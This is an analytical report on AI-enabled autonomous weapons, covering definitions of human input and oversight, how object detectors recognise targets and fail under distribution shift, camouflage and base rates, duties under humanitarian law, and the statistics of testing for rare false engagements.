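# Autonomous Weapons Without Human Input or Oversight: How the Risks Depend on Design and Use

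## What autonomous weapons are and what AI changes

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. People still decide to launch it and usually decide where it operates, for how long and against what kind of object, but nobody chooses the particular ship, vehicle or person it hits. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own, missiles that home in on enemy radars and, under a broad definition, land mines. More recently, some weapons have added machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from example data instead of getting them from a programmer. An AI-enabled autonomous weapon uses it to recognise targets, steer or plan an attack.

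The main harm at issue is false engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the weapon's users did not mean to attack or could not lawfully attack. Soldiers cause such harm with every kind of weapon, but an autonomous weapon can cause it before anyone has looked at the target, and sometimes when no one could have called off the strike.

### Two definitions and where they part

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still have no agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most cited definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy. It covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by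 ...". The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) uses a very similar definition, describing an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention".

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how an autonomous weapon triggers a strike. Its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radio signal. The weapon strikes when these measurements match a "target profile", a generalised pattern that represents a type of target. Mines work this way, so the ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. But the U.S. Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive, along with cyber capabilities and unguided munitions.

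The American directive and the ICRC also draw the lower boundary of autonomous weapons differently. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, so a missile that a crew sends against that formation is semi-autonomous. A missile allowed to hit any tank of a certain model that it comes across is autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends on how the crew uses them as well as on how engineers built them. The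 ICRC also excludes weapons that merely lock on to pre-defined targets from its definition of autonomous weapons, but that definition has no clause about tactics.

Sources describe the current state of autonomous weapons differently, largely because they disagree about what counts as one. The Congressional Research Service describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", whereas the ICRC says autonomous weapons are already being used in armed conflict.

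### Input, oversight and the loop

Human input is a person's decision about a particular engagement, such as choosing or approving the target. Human oversight is a person's ability to watch the weapon operate and to correct or stop it in time. A weapon can have either without the other. A gunner who picks out a tank and fires a homing missile at it has given input but may be unable to recall the missile. The operator of an automatic ship's gun gives no input when it fires at an incoming missile, but can watch and stop the firing. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes Israel's Harop drone as able to loiter over a battlefield and attack what it detects long after the soldiers who launched it have left, which would leave neither input nor oversight.

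Military writers usually speak of a "loop" instead. The Congressional Research Service describes a human as "in the loop" when an operator selects the targets, "on the loop" when the weapon selects them and an operator can monitor and halt the engagement, and "out of the loop" when the weapon acts without a person. "In the loop" therefore refers to human input, "on the loop" to oversight without input, and "out of the loop" to the absence of both. These terms are useful, but they put input and oversight on a single scale. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because an operator selects its target, even though there may be no oversight after launch.

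Usage is also inconsistent. The U.S. Department of Defense counts a weapon that operators only supervise as a type of autonomous weapon, while the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classifies these on-the-loop systems as "semi-autonomous". The entry also discusses a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area but that the commander can switch off. It argues that the off switch does not put a human on the loop, because the gun still selects and engages targets by itself and a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine".

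Human oversight of a weapon depends on having time to intervene. The American Phalanx ship gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft and holds 1,550, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds. An operator with a stop button has formal oversight throughout, but has it in practice only if a mistake becomes apparent within those seconds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, makes the broader point that time pressure and complexity can leave military oversight more formal than meaningful.

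### One attack, step by step

Suppose a crew sends out an armed drone to hunt tanks over a strip of front. The crew first activates it and sets its limits, so people are always present at this stage. The drone then flies a search pattern and scans the ground. It detects an object when part of the camera image stands out from the background, then classifies it as a tank, a lorry, a tractor or nothing of interest. During the search, detection and classification, a person may be watching the video and doing the same work, or may see nothing because the drone has no link to its operators.

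In the next step, selection, either an operator or the weapon chooses which detected object to attack. If an operator chooses, there is human input, and the U.S. Department of Defense classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. If a match with the target profile is enough to select the target, the weapon is autonomous. The other steps can be automated without changing the classification. The department lets a semi-autonomous weapon acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target in the final phase, as long as the operator decides which target to engage.

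If oversight prevents harm, it does so between target selection and the strike, a period that may last minutes or a fraction of a second. A person who assesses the result afterward may discover, before the next strike, that the weapon attacked the wrong target, but a weapon that assesses its own strike may check only whether the target is still there, not whether it was the right one.

Phalanx can carry out this whole sequence on its own. The U.S. Navy lists nearly the same steps as the gun's functions, namely search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The Navy first installed Phalanx in 1980, on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*.

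### Old weapons, and what AI adds

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, mentions other similar weapons: the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, the Brimstone anti-tank missile, and an American long-range missile that can pick out a particular ship in a group. The survey notes that autonomous target selection is not new.

Armed forces have mostly restricted their use of such weapons. According to the ICRC, they now generally use them only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines, the least sophisticated of these weapons, are the major exception. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, and the humanitarian consequences were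 bad enough to bring about treaties against them.

The restrictions made up for crude target profiles. A profile such as "emits like an air-defence radar" or "approaches the ship very fast" is tolerable only where hardly anything civilian fits it. A model trained on images could allow a more precise profile. If it can tell a tank from a tractor, a commander may feel able to send the weapon where there are both, let it look for several kinds of target, and leave it there longer. AI can also take over navigation and the choice of route, so the weapon needs less help along the way. In this way, the early weapons, which Wood and colleagues call "comparatively simple and constrained", give way to weapons deployed for longer and with fewer limits. A commander can loosen the restrictions without knowing whether the new profile is accurate enough to justify it.

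Radio jamming, which cuts the link between a weapon and its operator, and the need for speed also push militaries toward autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a general survey of dangers from AI, cites both pressures and reports a Ukrainian commander's remark that his side already conducts fully robotic operations. The ICRC sees the older restrictions eroding as militaries broaden the types of targets they attack and adopt "offensive" autonomous weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack.

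### Last-mile autonomy, full mission autonomy and swarms

Wood and colleagues argue that "AI" is too broad a category to criticise or regulate, and sort AI-enabled autonomous weapons into three classes.

Last-mile autonomy limits the machine's role to the end of an attack. In one version, people set tight parameters beforehand and the weapon makes the final selection within them, as Harpy and Brimstone already do. In the other, autonomy is a fallback for when the operator loses the link. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that it says keeps a drone on target through jamming or when the target moves. Whether a drone using this fallback counts as an autonomous weapon under the definitions above depends on who selects the target. If the operator marked the target before losing the link, the module is only carrying out a human choice, but if the drone goes on to find a target for itself,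 it has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight.

A weapon with full mission autonomy receives a broad goal, then makes and carries out its own plan. Development has concentrated on air combat. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma are examples, though they are usually intended to fly as "wingmen" under a human commander. The German firm Helsing has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter, with a person on board to supervise, against another Gripen flown by a pilot.

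In a swarm, many weapons coordinate with one another instead of each following an operator. Swarms have all the problems of single weapons, and they also raise the question of what an armed drone does when it loses contact with the others. Their collective behaviour may also be so unlike human reasoning that nobody can usefully oversee it as it happens.

All these weapons can act without human input, and sometimes without oversight, which the authors write brings potentially significant risks. They cite a 2023 survey by Rashid and colleagues for an overview, and add that the severity and exact nature of the risks depend on how people develop and deploy the weapons. Their paper gives more support to the point about development, since it deliberately sets aside the context of use. For example, the maker of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000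 frames of target images. The authors calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at computer or cinema frame rates, and they doubt that it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. Running time is an odd measure for a collection of still images. It would be more useful to know how many landscapes, seasons and disguises the images cover, which can't be determined from the advertised number. But the authors are right to ask whether this particular missile was trained on enough data, which is a question about one weapon rather than about AI in general.

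The ICRC gives better support for the point about deployment. Mines and ship guns both strike without a further human decision, and their records differ largely because militaries scattered the mines and supervised the guns. The choice of target matters as much. A weapon that reacts to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, while one meant for utility trucks repurposed by soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. However, careful use can only help so much. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to firing blind, and is unlawful in any setting.

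### Software that only recommends targets

Public debate often confuses autonomous weapons with decision-support systems, which sift intelligence and propose targets to people. Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best known of these systems. According to Israeli intelligence analysts who spoke to reporters, Lavender is essentially a database that scores individuals on such things as phone patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them as possible targets. Gospel does something similar for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. Wood and colleagues report that Israel says a human operator must approve every lethal or destructive action.

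Neither system applies force, so neither is an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's definition excludes such tools. Humans still have input, but it may be minimal. An officer can approve a ranked list without weighing a single name on it, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that systems meant for human control may in effect operate autonomously. That is a serious danger, but it arises when a person who is supposed to exercise judgement fails to do so. Giving that person more time per target or a better interface might help. These remedies would not work for an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves its targets after activation.

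### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

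These duties bind people. In the ICRC's view, the decision to attack always belongs to a human, who must judge whether the attack is lawful, although some advocates of autonomous weapons describe the machine as making a "decision". Because nobody needs to intervene after activation, the human must make that judgement beforehand, and it must cover every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. Lawyers disagree on whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole operation is one attack. The ICRC takes the stricter view that each strike is a separate attack that begins at activation.

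A longer deployment therefore requires more foresight from the person who starts it, and some of what that person must foresee can change during the deployment. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a lawful target while it carries them. The next day it may be carrying its owner's family, but it will match the target profile just as well.

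## How a weapon recognises a target, and how recognition fails

The target profile of a radar-hunting missile is a short list of signal features that one engineer can write down and another can check. An AI-enabled autonomous weapon's profile of a tank is instead stored in millions of numbers set by training in a neural network, and an engineer learns almost nothing by inspecting them one by one. It is easier to understand the profile by following an image through the weapon and seeing what comes out.

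### From image to attack

The network that recognises targets is called an object detector. It takes in a camera frame as a grid of numbers, passes the grid through many layers of filters, and puts out a list of boxes around parts of the picture. Each box has a class label, such as "tank" or "lorry", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software then merges boxes that overlap on the same object. Infrared and radar images go through much the same steps. The object often fills only a small part of the frame. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested detectors that search drone photographs for missing people, and most of those people took up no more than about 96 by 96 pixels, in frames up to 4,000 pixels wide.

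The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold set by a person and counts those above it as detections. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that the users of such a system commit to one threshold before a mission, so they cannot retune it as conditions change. A detection on a search drone puts a box on an operator's screen, but in an autonomous weapon it can start an attack. The weapon may first require the score to stay high over several frames, or the object to lie inside a permitted area. No person looks at the borderline cases, because whoever chose the threshold, perhaps months earlier, already decided how the weapon would treat them.

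The score looks like a probability but usually isn't one. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that nine in ten of the objects scoring 0.9 are tanks, and the gap between the score and the actual share of tanks is likely to be largest for objects and places missing from the training images.

### Missed targets against false engagements

Lowering the detector's threshold lets it detect more real targets, such as a half-hidden tank, but also makes it mistake more tractors for tanks. Raising the threshold does the opposite. Researchers measure this trade-off using recall, the share of real targets that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are real targets. Missed targets hurt the attacking army, while civilians suffer much of the harm from mistaken attacks.

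Any choice of threshold involves a judgement about how to weigh false alarms against missed targets. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared detectors that look for landmines lying on the ground, setting each detector's threshold to maximise its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also chose thresholds this way. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which is sensible for ranking software. But an army shouldn't use it to set a weapon's threshold by default, because that would mean accepting its trade-off between attacking tractors and missing tanks.

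Stricter rules for accepting a detection can sometimes raise precision with little loss of recall. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, trained detectors on simulated aerial images of a city, then added rules that discard suspect detections, using checks such as whether a "pedestrian" overlaps a "vehicle". For a detector trained only in clear weather and tested in bad weather, the rules raised precision from 0.35 to 0.62 on one test set, while recall fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. For a detector trained in snow, the same method raised precision only from 0.59 to 0.61, and recall fell from 0.55 to 0.50. How much a stricter rule improves safety depends on what kind of mistakes the detector was making.

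### Base rates

Precision also depends on how many civilian objects are around, which no engineer controls. Suppose a detector finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. Over an area with 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, it flags on average 9.5 military vehicles and 9.9 civilian ones. If the weapon attacks everything it flags, about half its attacks are false engagements. Over a stretch of front with 500 of each, the same detector flags on average 475 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so about 1% of the attacks are false engagements.

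In general, if p is the share of vehicles that are military, r the share of military vehicles the detector flags, and f the share of civilian vehicles it flags, then the share of attacks aimed at civilian vehicles is f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp). A few more cases show which of these quantities matter most.

| Military / civilian vehicles | Military found | Civilian flagged | Correct attacks | False engagements | Share wrong |
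|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 95% | 1% | 475 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 / 990 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 10 / 990, stricter threshold | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 / 990, unfamiliar conditions | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The last row describes an enemy column that has moved on before the weapon arrives. Every attack is then a false engagement, although the detector is as good as before. To reduce false engagements to 1% of attacks among 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles, while still finding 95% of the military ones, the detector would have to flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 10,000, a rate that is hard to demonstrate in tests. A detector's precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its precision on a battlefield with a different mix of objects.

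The same arithmetic applies to a human gunner, so it is not an argument against machines in particular. A detector that flags fewer civilian vehicles as targets than the gunner would, while finding as many military ones, will do less harm in the same place. But a commander who trusts the detector may use it for longer or over a wider area, where it will encounter more civilian vehicles that it could mistake for military ones.

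Real errors cluster, so the example makes the weapon look safer than it is by treating each civilian vehicle as a separate 1% risk. If one model of farm lorry looks like a rocket launcher to the network, the network may flag nearly every lorry of that model, so the danger to a district depends on which lorries its farmers drive.

### Distribution shift

The 95% and the 1% would come from tests, and they hold only in conditions like those of the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone whose camera view may not resemble anything in the development data. Weather, terrain, flying height, the sensor and the look of the objects can all differ. Armies are especially exposed to this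 problem. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, notes that large, representative military datasets are often too expensive or impossible to collect. According to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), developers often have only small, sensitive datasets, and public sources offer little variety.

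Armed forces keep much of their data on how well their weapons perform secret, so the public measurements come from research models doing related tasks. In simulations by Ngu and colleagues, a detector trained in clear weather was tested on new clear images. It found 62% of the objects (recall), and 75% of its detections were correct (precision). On three test sets that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, recall fell to between 14% and 35% and precision to between 16% and 50%. Detectors trained in a single kind of bad weather did better on all three sets, which suggests that harder training data helps, but none of them found more than 26% of the objects on the hardest set.

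A drop in a detector's overall score doesn't show whether it is missing more targets or making more false detections. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors on images of replica mines in Italy and tested them on images from the United States, where all 35 were less accurate. YOLOv12-S had the best overall score in Italy, but on the American images its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) fell from 0.918 to 0.459, and its recall (the share of mines it found) fell from 0.847 to 0.397. D-FINE-XLarge became more precise, rising from 0.911 to 0.978, while its recall fell from 0.764 to 0.361. Nobody could have predicted these different failures from the Italian results alone. A weapon that degraded like D-FINE-XLarge would mostly fail to attack, while one that degraded like YOLOv12-S would also attack the wrong things.

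One detector in the comparison, RF-DETR-L, held up fairly well in the United States, with a precision of 0.883 and a recall of 0.675, so a collapse in performance is not inevitable. But it is about fifteen times the size of YOLOv12-S, and on the same data-centre processor it handled 22 frames a second, compared with 401 for the smaller model. A cheap drone has limited computing power, which gives its designers a reason to pick the fast model that does well in the region it was trained on.

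The vehicle detector tested in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) did worse on new collections of images mostly because they were unfamiliar, rather than because they were harder. The researchers trained it on three collections of infrared drone images and scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and has a maximum of 100. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from those three collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth that a drone had filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. When the researchers added real training images from the fourth and fifth collections, the scores on those two rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Unfamiliarity therefore explains the whole shortfall on the fourth collection and most of it on the fifth.

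An army can seldom film and label a battlefield before fighting on it, so Eker and colleagues also used image generators to turn ordinary colour photographs from the unfamiliar collections into artificial infrared pictures for training. Training on the best of these pictures gave scores of 60.1 and 40.6, a real improvement but still below the results from genuine infrared images. Adding plain greyscale copies raised the scores by another one or two points.

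#### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

Recognition fails partly because a network uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, whether or not it has anything to do with the target. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a standard public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on the surrounding ground. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network had learned to use differences in ground clutter between the images of each vehicle type.

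That shortcut reduces accuracy in new places. Shaya trained the network on a second, larger set of 40 civilian vehicle models, using images from two simple scenes. It scored 96.8% on held-back images from those scenes, but 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes that were not in its training data. When Shaya hid everything except the vehicle, the score in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the 40-vehicle set, had already identified the step from simple to complex conditions as the deeper challenge. Telling 40 models apart is much harder than telling a tank from a car, so 22.8% is not an estimate of any weapon's accuracy. The drop in accuracy is the more important result, and tests confined to the first two scenes would have missed it.

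Shaya also tested the effect of gaps in the training library. The network had trained on images of 30 vehicle models at the radar angle used in the test, but on images of the other 10 only at an angle 45 degrees away. It named those 10 correctly in 9.0% of images and mistook them for one of the 30 vehicles it knew at that angle in 89.5%. Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted names rather than confidence scores, so it does not show how many of the errors a high confidence threshold would have stopped. Because the radar's angle is always known, Shaya proposes passing the image to an analyst whenever the nearest training angle is too far off. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, but its designers could make it hold fire in the same circumstances.

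#### Failures that leave no trace

A detector can also miss a person entirely, which, unlike a wrong name, leaves no output that somebody could check later. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who are at a high school in Texas, tested detectors trained on daylight photographs on 300 real drone images taken at night. The detectors found 2 of the 759 people. Extra training on artificially darkened pictures helped with other darkened pictures but not with the real night ones. The researchers stress that a frame with no detections looks the same whether nobody is there or the detector has missed everyone.

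If a weapon that hunts people fails to detect someone in the dark, it does not attack that person. The same failure becomes dangerous if designers rely on the detector as a safeguard, for instance to hold fire when bystanders are near the target, because the weapon is then allowed to fire when the detector finds no bystanders. A thermal camera would work in the dark, but Eker and colleagues show that infrared detectors have distribution shifts of their own.

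### The Cheongeom's 800,000 images

The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, is a good test of whether it helps to ask how much training data a weapon has had. It was trained on 800,000 images, which Wood and colleagues converted into roughly four to nine hours of video. South Korea completed the missile's final quality certification on 10 March 2026 with a launch from a light helicopter (Janes, 2026). The manufacturer, Hanwha Aerospace, has a production contract worth about $152 million, with deliveries due to finish by 2028 (FlightGlobal).

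The missile's 800,000 images are less impressive when converted into hours of video. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, which is why Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame of one of their collections. If the missile's images came from continuous filming, they could represent a few days of work at a handful of sites. But Wood and colleagues concede that the developers probably chose still frames with care.

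The conversion does not show that the training was too small, because the choice of images can matter more than their number. Eker and colleagues doubled their detector's score on the low-flying collection by adding 1,028 images from that collection to a much larger stock from elsewhere. For a missile meant for a few types of armoured vehicle in one part of the world, 800,000 well-chosen images might be plenty, but doubling a poorly chosen set of that size would not make it adequate. Neither the image count nor the number of hours gives the rate at which the missile's software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, which is needed for a base-rate calculation.

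The risk from recognition errors also depends on how the crew uses the missile. Usually, the crew designates a target and then launches. Asia Business Daily's *Cheonggeom Air-to-Ground Missile to Enter Mass Production in Q2* describes the AI as a way to capture stationary targets without the operator "in emergencies". Janes (2022) reported that the missile also has a mode that lets the operator pick a different target after launch. When the crew has already found the target, the missile may be tolerable even with an error rate that would be alarming in a drone searching a province for hours.

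### Camouflage and deception

An enemy can also cause distribution shift on purpose. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle from uncamouflaged photographs. On seven of those types it scored 86.6 mAP without camouflage and 56.8 with it. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground, and the vehicles were generally in plain view. The detector mainly confused similar vehicles when camouflage covered the details that distinguish them.

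Training can recover part of the loss. Using an image generator to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, without lowering it on uncamouflaged ones. Even pasting plain black bars over the vehicles raised it to 62.6. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images, so the figures are rough, but the improvement is clear.

The results are for camouflage that existed before the detector did. Unlike fog, an opponent can adapt when an army updates its software, and one who has watched a weapon fail can try to make it fail again. Deception can hide real targets or draw fire onto worthless ones, and it can also endanger people who take no part in it. For example, if camouflage lowers the detector's scores for real tanks and the army lowers the threshold in response, more tractors and lorries will score above it too.

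### When the label is right and the attack is unlawful

The failures described so far are all mistakes about what an object is, but some false engagements would happen even if the detector never made such a mistake. International humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they intend to surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act. If the target profile is "armed person in uniform", a wounded soldier lying incapacitated beside a rifle still matches it, and a benchmark would count the detection as correct. Precision is the share of detections that match the labels, and those labels may not show whether an attack would be lawful.

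The gap between a target's profile and its legal status is wider for some targets than for others. For a ship's defensive gun, the two almost always match, because an incoming missile cannot surrender or fall ill. A tank is harder to judge, because its crew may be surrendering while its outline stays the same. People are the hardest, because their status can change in seconds and may depend on what they intend.

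Designers could train a detector to recognise raised hands or a white flag, and that would probably prevent some unlawful killings. Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise. From above, a soldier lying still because of an injury can look much like one who is taking aim or hiding, and developers are unlikely to have many labelled pictures of either. It is also unclear how anyone could surrender to a machine when there are no soldiers there to take prisoners.

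Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, consider restraint that the law does not require. In what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases, a soldier hesitates to shoot an enemy who is a legitimate target but is bathing or enjoying the sun. They argue that a targeting system cannot train on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, and they hold that AI systems are incapable of this kind of insight. Their argument does not need so strong a claim about incapacity, which newer models that can describe a whole scene in words may weaken. For the weapons discussed here, it is enough that a detector whose only classes are "soldier" and "tank" cannot indicate that a soldier is bathing or surrendering.

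### Why opacity and autonomy make each other worse

The radar network that could identify a missing vehicle from the ground around it scored 99.1%, and the score did not reveal this shortcut. Wood and Rebera call a system opaque when neither its users nor its developers can reliably see how it gets from input to output. This can happen because the system has millions of steps, too many for a person to follow even if each one is understandable, or because training produced patterns whose connection to the task no human can identify. They argue that large machine-learning systems generally have both problems.

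Their main argument is that opacity and autonomy compound each other, which they illustrate with the same detector in two settings. In the first, security staff use it to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed person for reasons nobody could have predicted. A human looks at the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. In the second, the detector is part of an autonomous weapon that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat. Nobody reviews the video, so the same error leads to an attack. If the weapon is out of radio range, nobody can stop it.

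Users can try to make up for the lack of a human reviewer by restricting the weapon in advance, for instance by keeping it out of situations where it is likely to misidentify targets. This is harder when the detector is opaque, because users may not know which situations those are. A human reviewer and a well-understood detector can each make the lack of the other tolerable. An opaque autonomous weapon has neither, so its risk is greater than the sum of the risks from opacity and from the lack of review.

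The argument is sound, but opacity is a matter of degree. Shaya exposed the shortcut without looking inside the network, by blanking out part of the image and doing a couple of extra training runs. Experiments like this can reveal a weakness, and users can then set limits around it, but somebody has to think of the right experiment. Researchers first described the background effect in MSTAR more than twenty years ago, and Shaya still found it in the newer dataset. A network that had first trained on some 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more, though one might expect it to pay more attention to the vehicle. It scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed, while its score on complete images was the same 99.1%.

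Wood and Rebera's default is not to use an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters, and then to restrict it more tightly the less its users understand it. They also want operators to learn the signs that a system is near the limit of what it can do, much as a handler gets to know an animal. That could work for a weapon that operators use often and can observe. It is harder with one that flies out of contact and destroys itself on impact, since the operators may never see what it did wrong. Wood and Rebera also note that developers may update a system by retraining its model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the last version. An operator who has learned how one version fails may then be wrong about the next.

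## What development and testing can establish

Developers and testers can find out how a weapon fails before it reaches any operator, as they write its specification, collect training data, run simulations and hold field trials, and after fielding, when they check updates. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Engineers can test a conventional gun at a few settings and use theory to fill in the rest. For example, they can estimate where a shell fired at 15 degrees of elevation will land from shots at 10 and 20 degrees. Machine learning has no comparable theory, so a detector that recognises a lorry in drizzle and in heavy rain may still fail in ordinary rain.

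Testers therefore have to argue from a limited number of results to a much larger range of uses. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), such an argument usually consists of a claim (for instance, that a weapon attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it meets), evidence from tests, and reasoning that connects the two. Without the reasoning, the claim and evidence only appear to provide assurance. For autonomous weapons, the reasoning is usually the weak part because it has to show that the tests resemble the war in which the weapon will be used.

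### From specification to field trials

A specification defines what counts as a failure. If it requires a drone to find 90% of tanks but does not mention tractors, a drone that also attacks tractors can meet it. The Department of Defense wants testers involved when specifications are written, so that they can reject requirements nobody could check. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the American think tank CNAS, similarly recommends turning broad principles of responsible AI into quantities that testers can measure.

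Good training data reduces the risk that the weapon meets something unfamiliar. Developers keep part of the data back for testing, and the Department of Defense describes a dilemma in choosing that part. Testers learn little about new conditions from a good score if the test images are too similar to the training images, but if the images are too different, the model may fail and the testers learn nothing useful. The department adds that measures of how well a dataset matches the place of use are generally lacking, so for now experts have to judge by eye.

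More realistic training data is becoming available. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence is set to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. This should ease the shortage of military images. But drone pilots mostly point their cameras at things they may want to attack, so the footage probably shows too few farm vehicles and family cars to train a weapon not to attack them. Testers also cannot use the footage as an independent check once developers have trained the software on it.

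In the sequence that the Department of Defense recommends, the trained model next runs in a purely digital copy of the weapon, then in simulations with real hardware attached, then in a prototype and finally in a pre-production weapon. A computer can run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. Testers can also make changes that should not matter, such as moving a tree, and check whether the detector's output changes. This exposes some faults even when nobody has labelled the correct output. Simulation is good at finding software errors and failures in situations that somebody thought of, but a simulated tractor looks and moves the way its programmer assumed a tractor would, and real tractors may differ.

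Field trials reveal problems the programmer left out, such as mud on the lens or a radio that interferes with the camera, but they are slow and expensive. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons, calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible". The office wants simulation to fill the gap, provided testers keep comparing its predictions with physical results. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* acknowledges that rival powers currently develop weapons faster than the United States develops validated models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies.

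Militaries can get more live trials for the same money. CNAS points out that a test failure poses a different risk to human life when the aircraft is uncrewed, and it recommends adapting safety rules accordingly. An army that can accept losing drones in tests can test them closer to their limits.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose every trial has the same probability p of a failure, such as an attack on a civilian vehicle, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without any failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers ask how large p could be before such a clean run becomes implausible, and usually set the limit at 5%:

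(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. If any failures occur, testers need more trials.

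| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure | Trials needed, two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The last row gives the rate needed to keep false engagements rare among 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles. Showing that a drone meets this rate would take about 30,000 encounters with civilian vehicles without a false engagement.

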